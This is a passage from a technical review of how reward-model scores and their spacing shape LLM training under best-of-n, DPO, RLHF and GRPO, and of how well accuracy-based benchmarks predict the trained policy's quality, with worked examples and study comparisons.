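| Best-of-n | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| DPO on pairs labelled by the reward model | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| GRPO, two responses per prompt | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
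| GRPO, larger groups | No effect | No effect | No effect | Different policy |
| RLHF with a KL penalty | No effect | Same as changing β | Different policy | Different policy |
| Fixed cutoff | Different result | Different result | Different result | Different result |

### Methods that use only the order

Best-of-n compares scores only within a prompt. Balashankar and colleagues give a formula for its effect on a response's probability, which holds when ties are negligible and each individual response is rare:

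probability under best-of-n = n × starting probability × quantile^(n − 1)

With n = 4, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely, the median response half as likely, and a response at the 10th percentile 1/250 as likely. The order of responses near the top therefore matters most, and it matters more as n grows.

In the three-response example, the true rewards were 0 for the dangerous response, 9 for the adequate one and 10 for the excellent one, and the misleading reward model scored them 9, 9.5 and 10. If the starting policy gives each response equally often, best-of-4 returns the dangerous one only when all four samples are dangerous, which happens 1.2% of the time. The average true reward is 9.7 whether best-of-4 uses the true rewards or the misleading model's scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n,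 since it picks the response that the ground truth would pick. When a reward model ranks some responses in the wrong order, the loss depends on how much their true rewards differ.

DPO also uses only the order when a reward model labels the pairs. The loss in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) depends on the policy's probabilities and on which response won, so a reward margin of 0.01 has the same effect as a margin of 10. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently orders badly. A pair's weight is 0.5 when the two responses have equal implicit rewards and 0.05 when the chosen response's implicit reward is higher by 3.

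A reward model's labels are also perfectly consistent, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two implicit rewards widens, until training ends. If the labels were instead drawn at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, their frequencies would reflect the score differences. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) more directly trains the policy to reproduce an explicit reward model's scores.

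### RLHF with a KL penalty

The RLHF objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π_ref is the starting policy, and ∝ means that the right-hand side must be divided by its sum over all responses. For any two responses, the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). Only differences in reward matter, and each β by which one response's reward exceeds the other's multiplies its odds against the other by about 2.7.

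In the three-response example, with β = 2 and equal starting probabilities, the adequate response's true reward is 9 higher than the dangerous one's, which makes it 90 times as likely. The misleading reward model gives it a reward only 0.5 higher, which makes it 1.3 times as likely. The table shows the resulting policies.

| Scores used | β | Dangerous | Adequate | Excellent | Average true reward | KL divergence |
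|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 6.3 | 0 |
| True rewards | 2 | 0.4% | 37.6% | 62.0% | 9.6 | 0.41 |
| Misleading scores | 2 | 25.4% | 32.7% | 41.9% | 7.1 | 0.02 |
| Misleading scores | 0.375 | 5.2% | 19.8% | 75.0% | 9.3 | 0.41 |
| Misleading scores | 0.2 | 0.6% | 7.5% | 91.8% | 9.9 | 0.79 |

A reward model with perfect ranking accuracy thus leaves a one-in-four chance of a dangerous response. Lowering β to 0.2 fixes this, but the policy ends up almost twice as far from its starting point as it would with the true rewards. If the policy moves only as far as it would with the true rewards, the misleading scores still give a dangerous response 5.2% of the time, because their wrong spacing directs too much of the movement toward replacing adequate responses with excellent ones.

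No single β can correct a reward scale that varies between prompts. Suppose a policy has two equally likely answers to each of two prompts. On a medical prompt, one answer contains a dangerous error, and the true rewards of the two answers differ by 10. On the other prompt, one answer is clumsily worded, and the true rewards differ by 1. A reward model gets the second difference right but shrinks the first to 0.5.

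| Scores used | β | Dangerous error | Clumsy wording | Total KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 2 | 0.7% | 37.8% | 0.68 |
| Reward model | 2 | 43.8% | 37.8% | 0.04 |
| Reward model | 0.35 | 19.3% | 5.4% | 0.68 |
| Reward model | 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.005% | 1.35 |

At β = 0.1, the medical answers are as safe as they should be, but the policy has also eliminated clumsy wording, which had little value. If the total divergence stays at 0.68, the policy makes the dangerous error in 19% of cases. Testing accuracy within prompts would not reveal any problem with this reward model.

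Some experimental evidence suggests that the spacing between scores matters in practice. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) replaces each score with log σ(score − reference level) before RLHF. This keeps the order but compresses differences among high scores. An increase from 2 below the reference level to the reference level adds 1.43 to the transformed score, while an increase from 2 above to 4 above adds only 0.11. With this change, policies trained to be both helpful and harmless improved substantially. However, part of the gain may have come from a change in order, because the training combined two reward models, and transforming their scores before adding them can change the order of the totals.

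*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares selection and training directly, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. Three of its reward models performed about equally well in best-of-n, but two of them soon made the policy worse when used for training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. This fits the theory that RLHF depends on features that best-of-n ignores. It may also have happened because PPO can move the policy towards responses on which the scores are less reliable.

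### GRPO and the scale of each prompt

DeepSeek used GRPO to train its R1 reasoning models. For each prompt, the algorithm samples a group of responses and converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If a group contains the dangerous, adequate and excellent responses once each, the true rewards give advantages of −1.41, 0.59 and 0.82, and the misleading scores give −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The true rewards therefore encourage the adequate response, while the misleading scores do not, so GRPO still responds to the relative spacing of scores. Multiplying all of a prompt's scores by 1,000, however, would not change the advantages.

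In the medical example, GRPO would therefore undo the reward model's error, because a group with one good and one bad answer gets advantages of 1 and −1 on either prompt. The true rewards would produce the same advantages, so GRPO would also remove the information that the medical error matters ten times as much. GRPO discards the relative scale of different prompts whether it is right or wrong, and under Whitfill and Slocum's theorem that scale is part of what a developer needs to rank policies.

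When GRPO samples two responses per prompt, the size of the gap between their rewards doesn't affect the advantages. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that the better response always gets 1 and the other −1, which makes the reward term equivalent to the pairwise preferences used in Nash learning. The paper also derives the probabilities at which training settles, ignoring GRPO's limit on the size of each update. For a question with two answers that start out equally likely, and β = 0.04 (the default in a popular software library at the time), the formula gives the better answer a final probability of 98%, whether its reward is higher by 0.01 or by 100. The standard RLHF solution would give it 56% for a lead of 0.01.

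In very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by it. As a policy concentrates on a few responses, its scores vary less, so the penalty for moving away from the starting policy weakens. Vojnovic and Yun show that dropping the division makes the reward term the same as in ordinary RLHF. GRPO's penalty also differs from the usual one, since near the final policy it acts like the KL divergence with the two policies swapped.

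*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls the unequal weighting of prompts a "difficulty bias" and proposes Dr. GRPO, a version without the division by the standard deviation of rewards. For answers graded only as right or wrong, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, in large groups, GRPO weights a small improvement in the success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). An improvement counts about five times as much on a question that the policy gets right 1% of the time as on one it gets right half the time, whereas Dr. GRPO weights the two equally.

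A forecasting example shows what the division can do. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group contains two forecasts, 70% and 90%. The reward is the negative Brier score, so the honest forecast of 70% gets the highest reward on average.

| Outcome | Probability | Advantage of the 90% forecast without division | Advantage with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | 0.04 | 1 |
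| Event does not happen | 30% | −0.16 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.02 | 0.40 |

The overconfident forecast usually wins by a small margin but occasionally loses by a large one. The division makes these margins equal, so training favours overconfidence. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found this overconfidence in experiments, and removing the division kept predictions calibrated. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a forecasting model with and without the division. It made the predicted probabilities significantly worse but had no significant effect on how often the model's top choice was right, so a purely ordinal test would not have detected the problem.

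Division also amplifies noise. If all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, most of the variation in their scores may be error, and GRPO scales it up to the size of a real difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the resulting error in the training signal, and this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses when a Bradley–Terry reward model supplied the scores, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and noise-free.

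Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make results worse. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. With ordinary GRPO, 76% of outputs had the correct format and average accuracy was 30.2%. Without the division, no outputs had the correct format and accuracy was 29.3%. Standardising each reward separately worked best, with 81% correct format and 32.8% accuracy. When a developer adds several rewards together, their relative scales determine which one training optimises.

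### Cutoffs

A cutoff is the only method in the table that uses absolute scores. A cutoff of 5 would block the dangerous response and pass the other two if applied to the true rewards. Applied to the misleading reward model's scores, it would pass all three, since the lowest is 9. The model would be just as accurate if it scored the responses −1, −0.5 and 0, but the same cutoff would then block all three.

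Preference data can't determine which of these is right, because they don't fix each prompt's zero point. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier projects shifted scores so that each prompt's average was zero. A cutoff at zero then passes the responses that are better than average for their prompt, so some will pass even if every response to that prompt is dangerous. To refuse such prompts reliably, a developer needs labels for whether each response is acceptable in itself.

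### Reward variance and the speed of training

The formula for the best policy under RLHF describes the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion. Developers usually stop much earlier, so the speed of training also matters. Policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, repeatedly sample responses and adjust their probabilities according to how far each score is above or below average. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, each adjustment is tiny.

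Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the average squared distance of a response's score from the policy's average score on that prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between two randomly sampled responses. Accuracy depends only on the signs of those differences, so a reward model can have perfect accuracy and almost no variance. Their main theorem says that raising the average reward by a given amount takes at least

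constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to both the ground-truth reward and the reward model's own scores, however accurate the reward model is.

The proof starts from an earlier result that low reward variance makes the gradient small, so each training step changes the policy very little. Training could still speed up if the gradient grew quickly after the first few steps, so Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives of the objective are small. This keeps the policy close to its starting point and the gradient close to zero. The theorem assumes exact gradients and extremely small steps, and its constant depends on response length and on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters.

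A second theorem shows that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it much faster. The inaccurate model gives one good response a far higher score than the rest and orders all the other pairs wrongly. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy is at most 0.2%, yet the policy quickly learns to give the good response. The theorem covers only a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every response, and it doesn't show that such reward models are common.

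Reward variance also depends on the policy. Even a large reward gap between two responses adds no variance if the policy never produces one of them. The best reward model for one language model can therefore be a poor choice for another, which a single benchmark ranking can't show.

### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models, using the reward model ArmoRM as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by dividing the ground-truth rewards by 1,000 on half the prompts, which kept the order of the responses to each prompt but reduced the variance of the rewards.

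| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Shrunken ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Each model's scores were rescaled to an overall variance of 1 before variance was measured, so the figures are the share of the variation that lies within prompts. This share also determines how much within-prompt agreement contributes to a pooled correlation.

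Training with the shrunken ground truth raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate reward models did. Even the unaltered ground truth raised it more slowly than one of the trained reward models for about the first pass through the prompts. Across the six reward models other than the unaltered ground truth, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after half a pass. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on Pythia's responses and −0.51 for accuracy on the dataset's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

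These correlations are weak evidence that variance is a better predictor than accuracy in general. Ranking the five trained reward models by variance or by accuracy on Pythia's responses gives the same order. The two rankings differ only when the sixth model is included, and the researchers built that model to be accurate and slow. In four variations of the experiment, with a smaller Pythia model and other changes, the correlation between variance and the gain in true reward was only 0.26 to 0.41.

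Accuracy still matters because it determines whether the true reward rises with the score. With the trained reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could eventually fall as the policy exploited the models' errors. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward with less divergence from the starting policy.

Multiplying all the scores by a large number doesn't solve the problem either. It raises the variance, but it also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from a few samples. In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that it didn't change the pattern. They instead suggest training reward models to leave larger margins between responses.

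GRPO should remove much of the disadvantage of the shrunken ground truth, because its division restores the scale on every prompt. Razin and colleagues didn't test this. Their GRPO runs used only four public reward models, which they also tested with RLOO, the policy gradient method from the main experiment. RLOO compares each score with the others for the same prompt but doesn't divide by their standard deviation. These are the results for Pythia-1B:

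| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | True gain with RLOO | True gain with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.405 | 70.0% | 0.176 | 0.131 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.528 | 70.0% | 0.148 | 0.067 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.544 | 70.5% | 0.173 | 0.101 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 63.9% | 0.108 | 0.080 |

The reward model with the lowest variance gave the largest gain in true reward under both methods, although its lead over RM-Tulu-V2-8B under RLOO was within the variation between runs. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance, and training against it raised its own score the most, but because its accuracy was low, little of that gain carried over to the true reward. With a Llama model of similar size, the four gains under GRPO ranged from 0.274 to 0.290, too close to tell apart.

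The theorem is compatible with these results because it implies that very low variance slows training, but not that more variance is always better. *MMR1* (2025) proves that, for a basic policy gradient method, higher variance on a prompt guarantees a larger minimum improvement, and extends the analysis to GRPO. But that improvement is in the reward used for training, so it helps users only as far as the reward model is right.

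## Which measure best predicts how a trained model turns out?

Researchers test whether a measure predicts results by calculating it for several reward models, using each one for selection or training, and checking whether the reward models that scored well also produced good policies. These studies are small because every data point needs its own training run. Their findings vary widely, with a correlation between accuracy and the outcome of 0.75 in one experiment and below zero in others.

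### Reward models that differ in label noise

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from one 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All the preference data came from the same pool of about 105,000 pairs, but the researchers reversed a different share of the labels for each reward model. Each of the ten then served in turn as the ground truth for the other nine, which gives 90 combinations. The outcome was the share of the possible gain that a policy kept when it followed the reward model instead of the ground truth:

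share of gain kept = (policy from reward model − starting policy) / (policy from ground truth − starting policy)

Each term is an average ground-truth reward. The paper treats this figure as a measure of regret, although a high value is good.

The researchers used the reward models for best-of-n selection with n = 1,280 and for PPO training without a KL penalty. They measured accuracy on RewardBench and also used its 2,733 distinct prompts for selection and training.

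| Correlation between accuracy and share of gain kept | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The policy from the most accurate reward model had an average reciprocal rank of 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, while a random pick among nine would average 0.31. Accuracy was therefore a useful predictor, but reward models of similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results.

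Wen and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt to compare accuracy with other measures. The table gives each measure's Spearman correlation with the share of gain kept.

| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Recovery in best-of-5 | 0.666 | 0.670 |
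| NDCG, with ranks as labels | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Chatterjee's ξ | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.173 | 0.063 |
| Accuracy with only two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |

Apart from ECE, the measures that use five responses predict about equally well. Without ties in the scores, tau and accuracy should predict equally well, yet they differ by 0.009 and 0.015. Wen and colleagues used tau-b, which adjusts for ties, but they describe ties as rare, so the differences are more likely due to chance, and other gaps of this size mean little. Chatterjee's ξ came first, which is odd because it gives a perfectly reversed ranking the same value as a perfect one. It sorts the responses by ground-truth reward and adds up how far the reward model's rank jumps from each response to the next, and these jumps are the same size in both rankings.

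ECE was a poor predictor, but it depends on the overall scale of the scores, which affects neither best-of-n nor the best policy under PPO without a KL penalty.

The choice of prompts affected how well accuracy predicted the outcome more than the choice of ranking measure did. For best-of-n on mathematics prompts, accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy in the other four categories. With PPO, no category's accuracy predicted the mathematics results well, and the correlation for accuracy on mathematics itself was only 0.15.

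The choice of responses to compare also matters. The most informative pairs set a middling response against a poor one for best-of-n, and a top response against a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues attribute the PPO result to PPO pushing the policy further towards highly rated responses. For a fixed total number of responses, having more per prompt was generally better than having more prompts, but ranking more responses per prompt takes more comparisons. In a simulation with noisy annotators and a fixed number of comparisons, extra responses per prompt still helped to predict best-of-n results, though the benefit shrank quickly, and they made no significant difference for PPO.

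Wen and colleagues also work out how accuracy should relate to over-optimisation in the simplest case, where the score is the ground-truth reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. A high-scoring response then owes part of its score to lucky noise. The share of a gain in score that is real is

variance of reward / (variance of reward + variance of noise)

They solve the relationship with accuracy numerically, but the share is simply the square of Pearson's correlation, so the earlier formula for accuracy gives it directly:

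real share = sin²(180° × (accuracy − 1/2))

An accuracy of 70% implies that 35% of the gain is real, 80% implies 65%, and 90% implies 90%. Some of the measured best-of-n results don't fit this curve. The true reward barely fell as selection grew stronger when the ground truth was the reward model trained on unaltered labels. When the ground truth was instead the model trained with 15% of its labels reversed, the true reward eventually fell for nearly every other reward model, which independent noise alone can't explain.

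The ten reward models differ mainly in how much random noise their labels contained, and this noise lowers both accuracy and results. Reward models from different developers also differ in their data, base models and biases, so accuracy may predict their results less well.

### Votes on the finished models

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested nine public reward models by having real users compare language models trained with them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. The highest-ranked response became the chosen one, and the rejected one came from a random lower rank, which was the same for all nine reward models. They used DPO to train a separate copy of the Llama model on each of the nine datasets. They then put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena alongside unaltered models and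 collected 12,190 blind votes over six days.

The best copy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, a gap that corresponds to the best winning about 56% of votes against the worst. The original model scored 1178, higher than four of the nine copies, but those four differences were within the margin of error.

Frick and colleagues compared these scores with the reward models' results on their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. One part of the benchmark contains 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena on responses from 20 chatbots. Accuracy on individual votes predicted the outcome best. The correlation between the reward model's table of win rates between chatbots and the real table had some predictive power. The Spearman and Kendall correlations between its ranking of the 20 chatbots and the users' ranking had almost none.

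Frick and colleagues think accuracy predicted better because it is measured on single pairs of responses, while the rank correlations aggregate over all of a chatbot's responses. The training method supports this explanation, since DPO depended on which of one model's 16 responses to a prompt scored highest. A reward model can rank 20 chatbots well on average and still choose poorly among 16 similar responses.

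For nearly every measure, a reward model's scores on its weaker categories of prompts, such as coding or hard prompts, correlated more strongly with the final votes than its typical score did. The correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80. The researchers suggest that a language model can exploit any domain in which its reward model is weak.

The other part of the benchmark has 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check, with 32 responses to each. Here accuracy and the area under the ROC curve predicted the votes best, and mathematics was the most predictive subject. Average accuracy on this part has a correlation of 0.60 with the final Arena scores, but this drops to 0.33 without the top reward model, Athene-RM-70B.

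Nine reward models are too few to rank the measures with confidence. The paper's headline correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and a measured correlation of zero could reflect a true correlation as high as 0.66. The researchers also compared 12 measures in 12 domains, so the best measure's correlation is probably inflated.

Accuracy on human votes also had an advantage because the benchmark's votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. When the researchers adjusted the final scores for style, such as length and formatting, the correlations fell slightly for the human-preference measures but not for the correctness measures. Accuracy on votes therefore predicted the final scores partly because it reflected how far a reward model shares Arena users' taste in style.

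### Benchmark scores and model families

The original RewardBench was a poor predictor in the same experiment. Among these nine strong reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with a lower rating from users. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) likewise report a weak correlation between scores on existing benchmarks and the performance of optimised policies.

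Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 partly to close this gap, and their paper later appeared under the title *RewardEval*. They took most of the prompts from unpublished conversations, because a benchmark that shares prompts with the tests of the finished model could predict those test results merely because of the overlap. They report that its scores correlate strongly with best-of-n results, but they call it only a helpful signal for PPO.

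The best reward model for PPO depended on the policy. If the reward model and the policy were built from different base models, the trained policy could be significantly worse. A developer who takes the top reward model on the leaderboard may therefore get a worse policy than one who takes a lower-ranked reward model built from the same base model as the policy. This fits Razin and colleagues' argument that reward variance, and with it the speed of training, depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

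Malik and colleagues also warn that such correlations depend on the downstream tasks a researcher chooses, so it is difficult to say which benchmark predicts best in general.

### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy counts every wrong ordering as a fault. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) argues that some errors make no difference to policy gradient training and that others speed it up.

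Their argument starts from how training changes a policy. In the simplest case, where reinforcing one response does not directly affect the others, each response gets a push of

push = probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score)

A response that scores above average gets a positive push, and a common response gets a larger one than a rare response. In one of their experiments, the best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%, a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three poor responses share the rest. The formula gives these first pushes:

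| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Push with true rewards | Push if the mediocre response scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each poor response | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre response gets eight times the push of the best one, and the best response at first becomes less likely. Training stalls once the policy gives the mediocre response almost every time, because reward variance is then close to zero. If the mediocre response wrongly scores −1, training moves the policy directly to the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that training can take arbitrarily longer with the true rewards than with the wrong ones if the best response is rare enough at the start.

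They sort errors as follows:

| Error in the score | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A wrong score that is still below the policy's starting average | Usually none, because the response gets no positive push |
| A wrong score for a response the policy almost never gives | Almost none |
| A low score for a mediocre response that is commoner than the best one | Can speed up training |
| A middling score for a bad response that is commoner than the best one | Can stall training at the bad response |
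| A higher score for a bad response than for the best one | Can lead the policy to the bad response |

The proofs cover a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple kind of policy. The similarity between responses also matters. If reinforcing the mediocre response also makes the best one more likely, the mediocre response does not necessarily hinder training.

The error in the example helps because it puts the mediocre response's score below the policy's average, more than because it changes the order of the responses. A score of −0.95 would also be below the average and would keep all five responses in the right order, so a reward model with perfect accuracy could give the same benefit.

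From this classification Shang and colleagues derive harm-aware accuracy. It forgives a wrong ordering if every rejected response scores below the policy's own average on that prompt:

harm-aware accuracy = share of test prompts on which highest rejected score < max(chosen score, policy's average score)

Suppose the chosen response scores 1, the rejected one 2, and the policy's own responses average 3. This is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because training would discourage both responses anyway. The tester needs only preference labels and a few responses from the policy; Shang and colleagues sampled ten per prompt. Harm-aware accuracy is partly cardinal, since the average depends on the spacing of the scores. But a reward model could get 100% by scoring everything in the test set below the policy's own responses, whatever order it put them in.

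The researchers tested the measure with 13 public reward models and four small language models. They trained each language model with RLOO on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and used ArmoRM as the ground truth. The table shows the Spearman correlations, calculated from their published results, between each kind of accuracy and the gain in true reward. It also shows how much of the best available gain a developer would lose by picking the reward model that scores highest on each kind of accuracy.

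| Language model | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Gain lost, accuracy | Gain lost, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

Shang and colleagues conclude that harm-aware accuracy usually predicts the outcome better than ordinary accuracy, but that its correlation with the outcome stays below 0.4. Only the two Llama models show a clear improvement. For Qwen, which had no instruction training, the two measures are almost identical, presumably because the policy's own responses scored so low that almost no errors could be forgiven. The zeros for the Llama models also depend on a single change, from a reward model with 86.4% ordinary accuracy to one with 85.0%, which is a difference of seven of the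 500 test prompts. Weighting each test pair by how likely the policy is to produce the pair's responses, as the theory suggests, did not help consistently.

A reward model's effect can depend heavily on the policy it is used to train, as internlm2-1_8b-reward shows. Its accuracy was 82.8%, in the middle of the 13 reward models. The other 12 raised Llama-3.2-1B's true reward by 0.35 to 0.46, but this one lowered it by 1.95, and a GPT judge preferred the trained model to the starting model only 0.9% of the time. Harm-aware accuracy, at 85.0% for Llama-3.2-1B, did not predict this drop either. The same reward model also made the Qwen model much worse, yet it gave OLMo the largest gain of all 13.

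### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Reward models | Use of the scores | Source of the outcome | How well accuracy predicted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 that differ in label noise | Best-of-n; PPO without KL penalty | Another of the ten | 0.75 for best-of-n, 0.61 for PPO |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 leading public models | DPO | Human votes | Up to 0.80 on similar votes, negative on RewardBench |
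| Malik and colleagues | Public models and their own | Best-of-n; PPO | Downstream evaluations | Strongly for best-of-n, less reliably for PPO |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 public models | RLOO | ArmoRM's scores | −0.2 to 0.3 |

Accuracy was a better predictor when the candidate responses stayed fixed, as in best-of-n and in Frick and colleagues' DPO training, which used responses sampled beforehand. PPO and RLOO keep sampling from a policy that changes during training, so the reward model eventually scores responses unlike those in the test.

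The correlation between accuracy and outcome shrinks when the reward models being compared have similar accuracies. Suppose the correlation is 0.75 over a broad set of reward models. In a second set whose accuracies are only a third as spread out, it falls to 0.35 if everything else that affects the outcome varies as before. The 13 reward models in Shang and colleagues' main test all had accuracies between 78% and 86%. Frick and colleagues chose popular reward models with high scores, which they expected to be the hardest to tell apart.

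The evidence is mixed on whether test responses should come from the model being optimised. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on a benchmark can mislead, because RLHF applies the reward model only to the policy's own responses to the training prompts. But when Wen and colleagues replaced RewardBench's responses with ones from the language model they were optimising, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose only from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO.

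Changing the prompts reduced accuracy's predictive power more. The more RewardBench prompts Wen and colleagues paraphrased or replaced for the accuracy test, the less well accuracy predicted PPO results. When Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, it was much less predictive, and the correlations were negative. The top reward model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard produced the second-smallest gain for Llama-3.2-3B, while the one with the lowest listed score produced the second-largest.

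That last comparison depends on treating ArmoRM as the ground truth. Shang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B using the largest Llama-based reward model in the Skywork family as the ground truth instead. Their published figures give a correlation of 0.76 for ordinary accuracy and 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy, far above the limit of 0.4 in the main experiment. This is partly because five of the 13 reward models were also from Skywork, and those five produced the largest gains. Without them, the correlations are about 0.5 and 0.7. A synthetic ground truth therefore favours reward models that resemble it, and results from one ground truth can't show how well a measure would predict human opinion.

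Accuracy also predicted poorly when a GPT judge compared the policies' responses. For Llama-3.2-3B, the most accurate reward model by ArmoRM's labels produced the policy with the lowest win rate against the starting model, 65%, and the least accurate one produced the policy with the highest, 77%. Each win rate comes from a single training run.

### Why distances may still matter

In these studies, accuracy did about as well as any other measure and calibration error did badly. This is only limited evidence for favouring ordinal measures, because the studies hardly tested whether the distances between scores are right.

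ECE depends on the overall scale of the scores, but most of the methods they used do not. Shang and colleagues removed differences in scale by standardising the scores in each training batch. Frick and colleagues included a Brier score, but it measured confidence in the ranking of whole chatbots, and their DPO training didn't use the size of the gap between scores.

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, Pearson's correlation predicted how a trained model turned out no better than accuracy did. They calculated the correlation separately for each prompt and averaged the results. Because Pearson's correlation doesn't depend on scale, this average hides errors in the relative scale of different prompts, which matter in RLHF. Their reward models also came from the same base model and data, so a model that ordered responses better probably spaced them better too.

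Best-of-5 recovery is a stricter test because it counts how much true reward each wrong choice loses. It also predicted no better than accuracy. However, weighting mistakes by the reward they lose helps only if some reward models lose more per mistake than others of equal accuracy. There is little reason to expect such differences from random label noise, but they would arise if a reward model failed to recognize dangerous medical advice.

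A fairer test would compare reward models that rank responses equally well but space their scores differently, as Razin and colleagues did when they shrank the ground-truth reward on half the prompts. In a related experiment without a learned reward model, Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B to write responses that satisfy two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave a full point only for satisfying both. The two versions never order a pair of responses in opposite ways, but the second gives responses that satisfy one constraint the same reward as those that satisfy neither.

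When one constraint was much easier than the other, the reward with half points could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while the stricter reward could teach both. In the featured case, the stricter reward taught both in about half the runs, and in the rest the policy learned neither. When the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work well. Shang and colleagues suspect that measures based only on rankings are inherently limited, because a ranking gives only coarse information about the true reward.

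## When does high ranking agreement hide costly errors?

Accuracy counts a reward model's mistakes, but the reward that a developer loses also depends on how much each mistake costs. For any set of preference pairs,

average loss per pair = error rate × average stake of the misordered pairs

Accuracy is 1 minus the error rate, so it carries no information about the stakes.

Suppose a test has 98 pairs with a stake of 1 and two with a stake of 100. One reward model misorders ten of the low-stake pairs, and another misorders only the two high-stake pairs.

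| Misordered pairs | Accuracy | Average stake of misordered pairs | Reward lost | Stake-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small | 90% | 1 | 10 | 96.6% |
| Two large | 98% | 100 | 200 | 32.9% |

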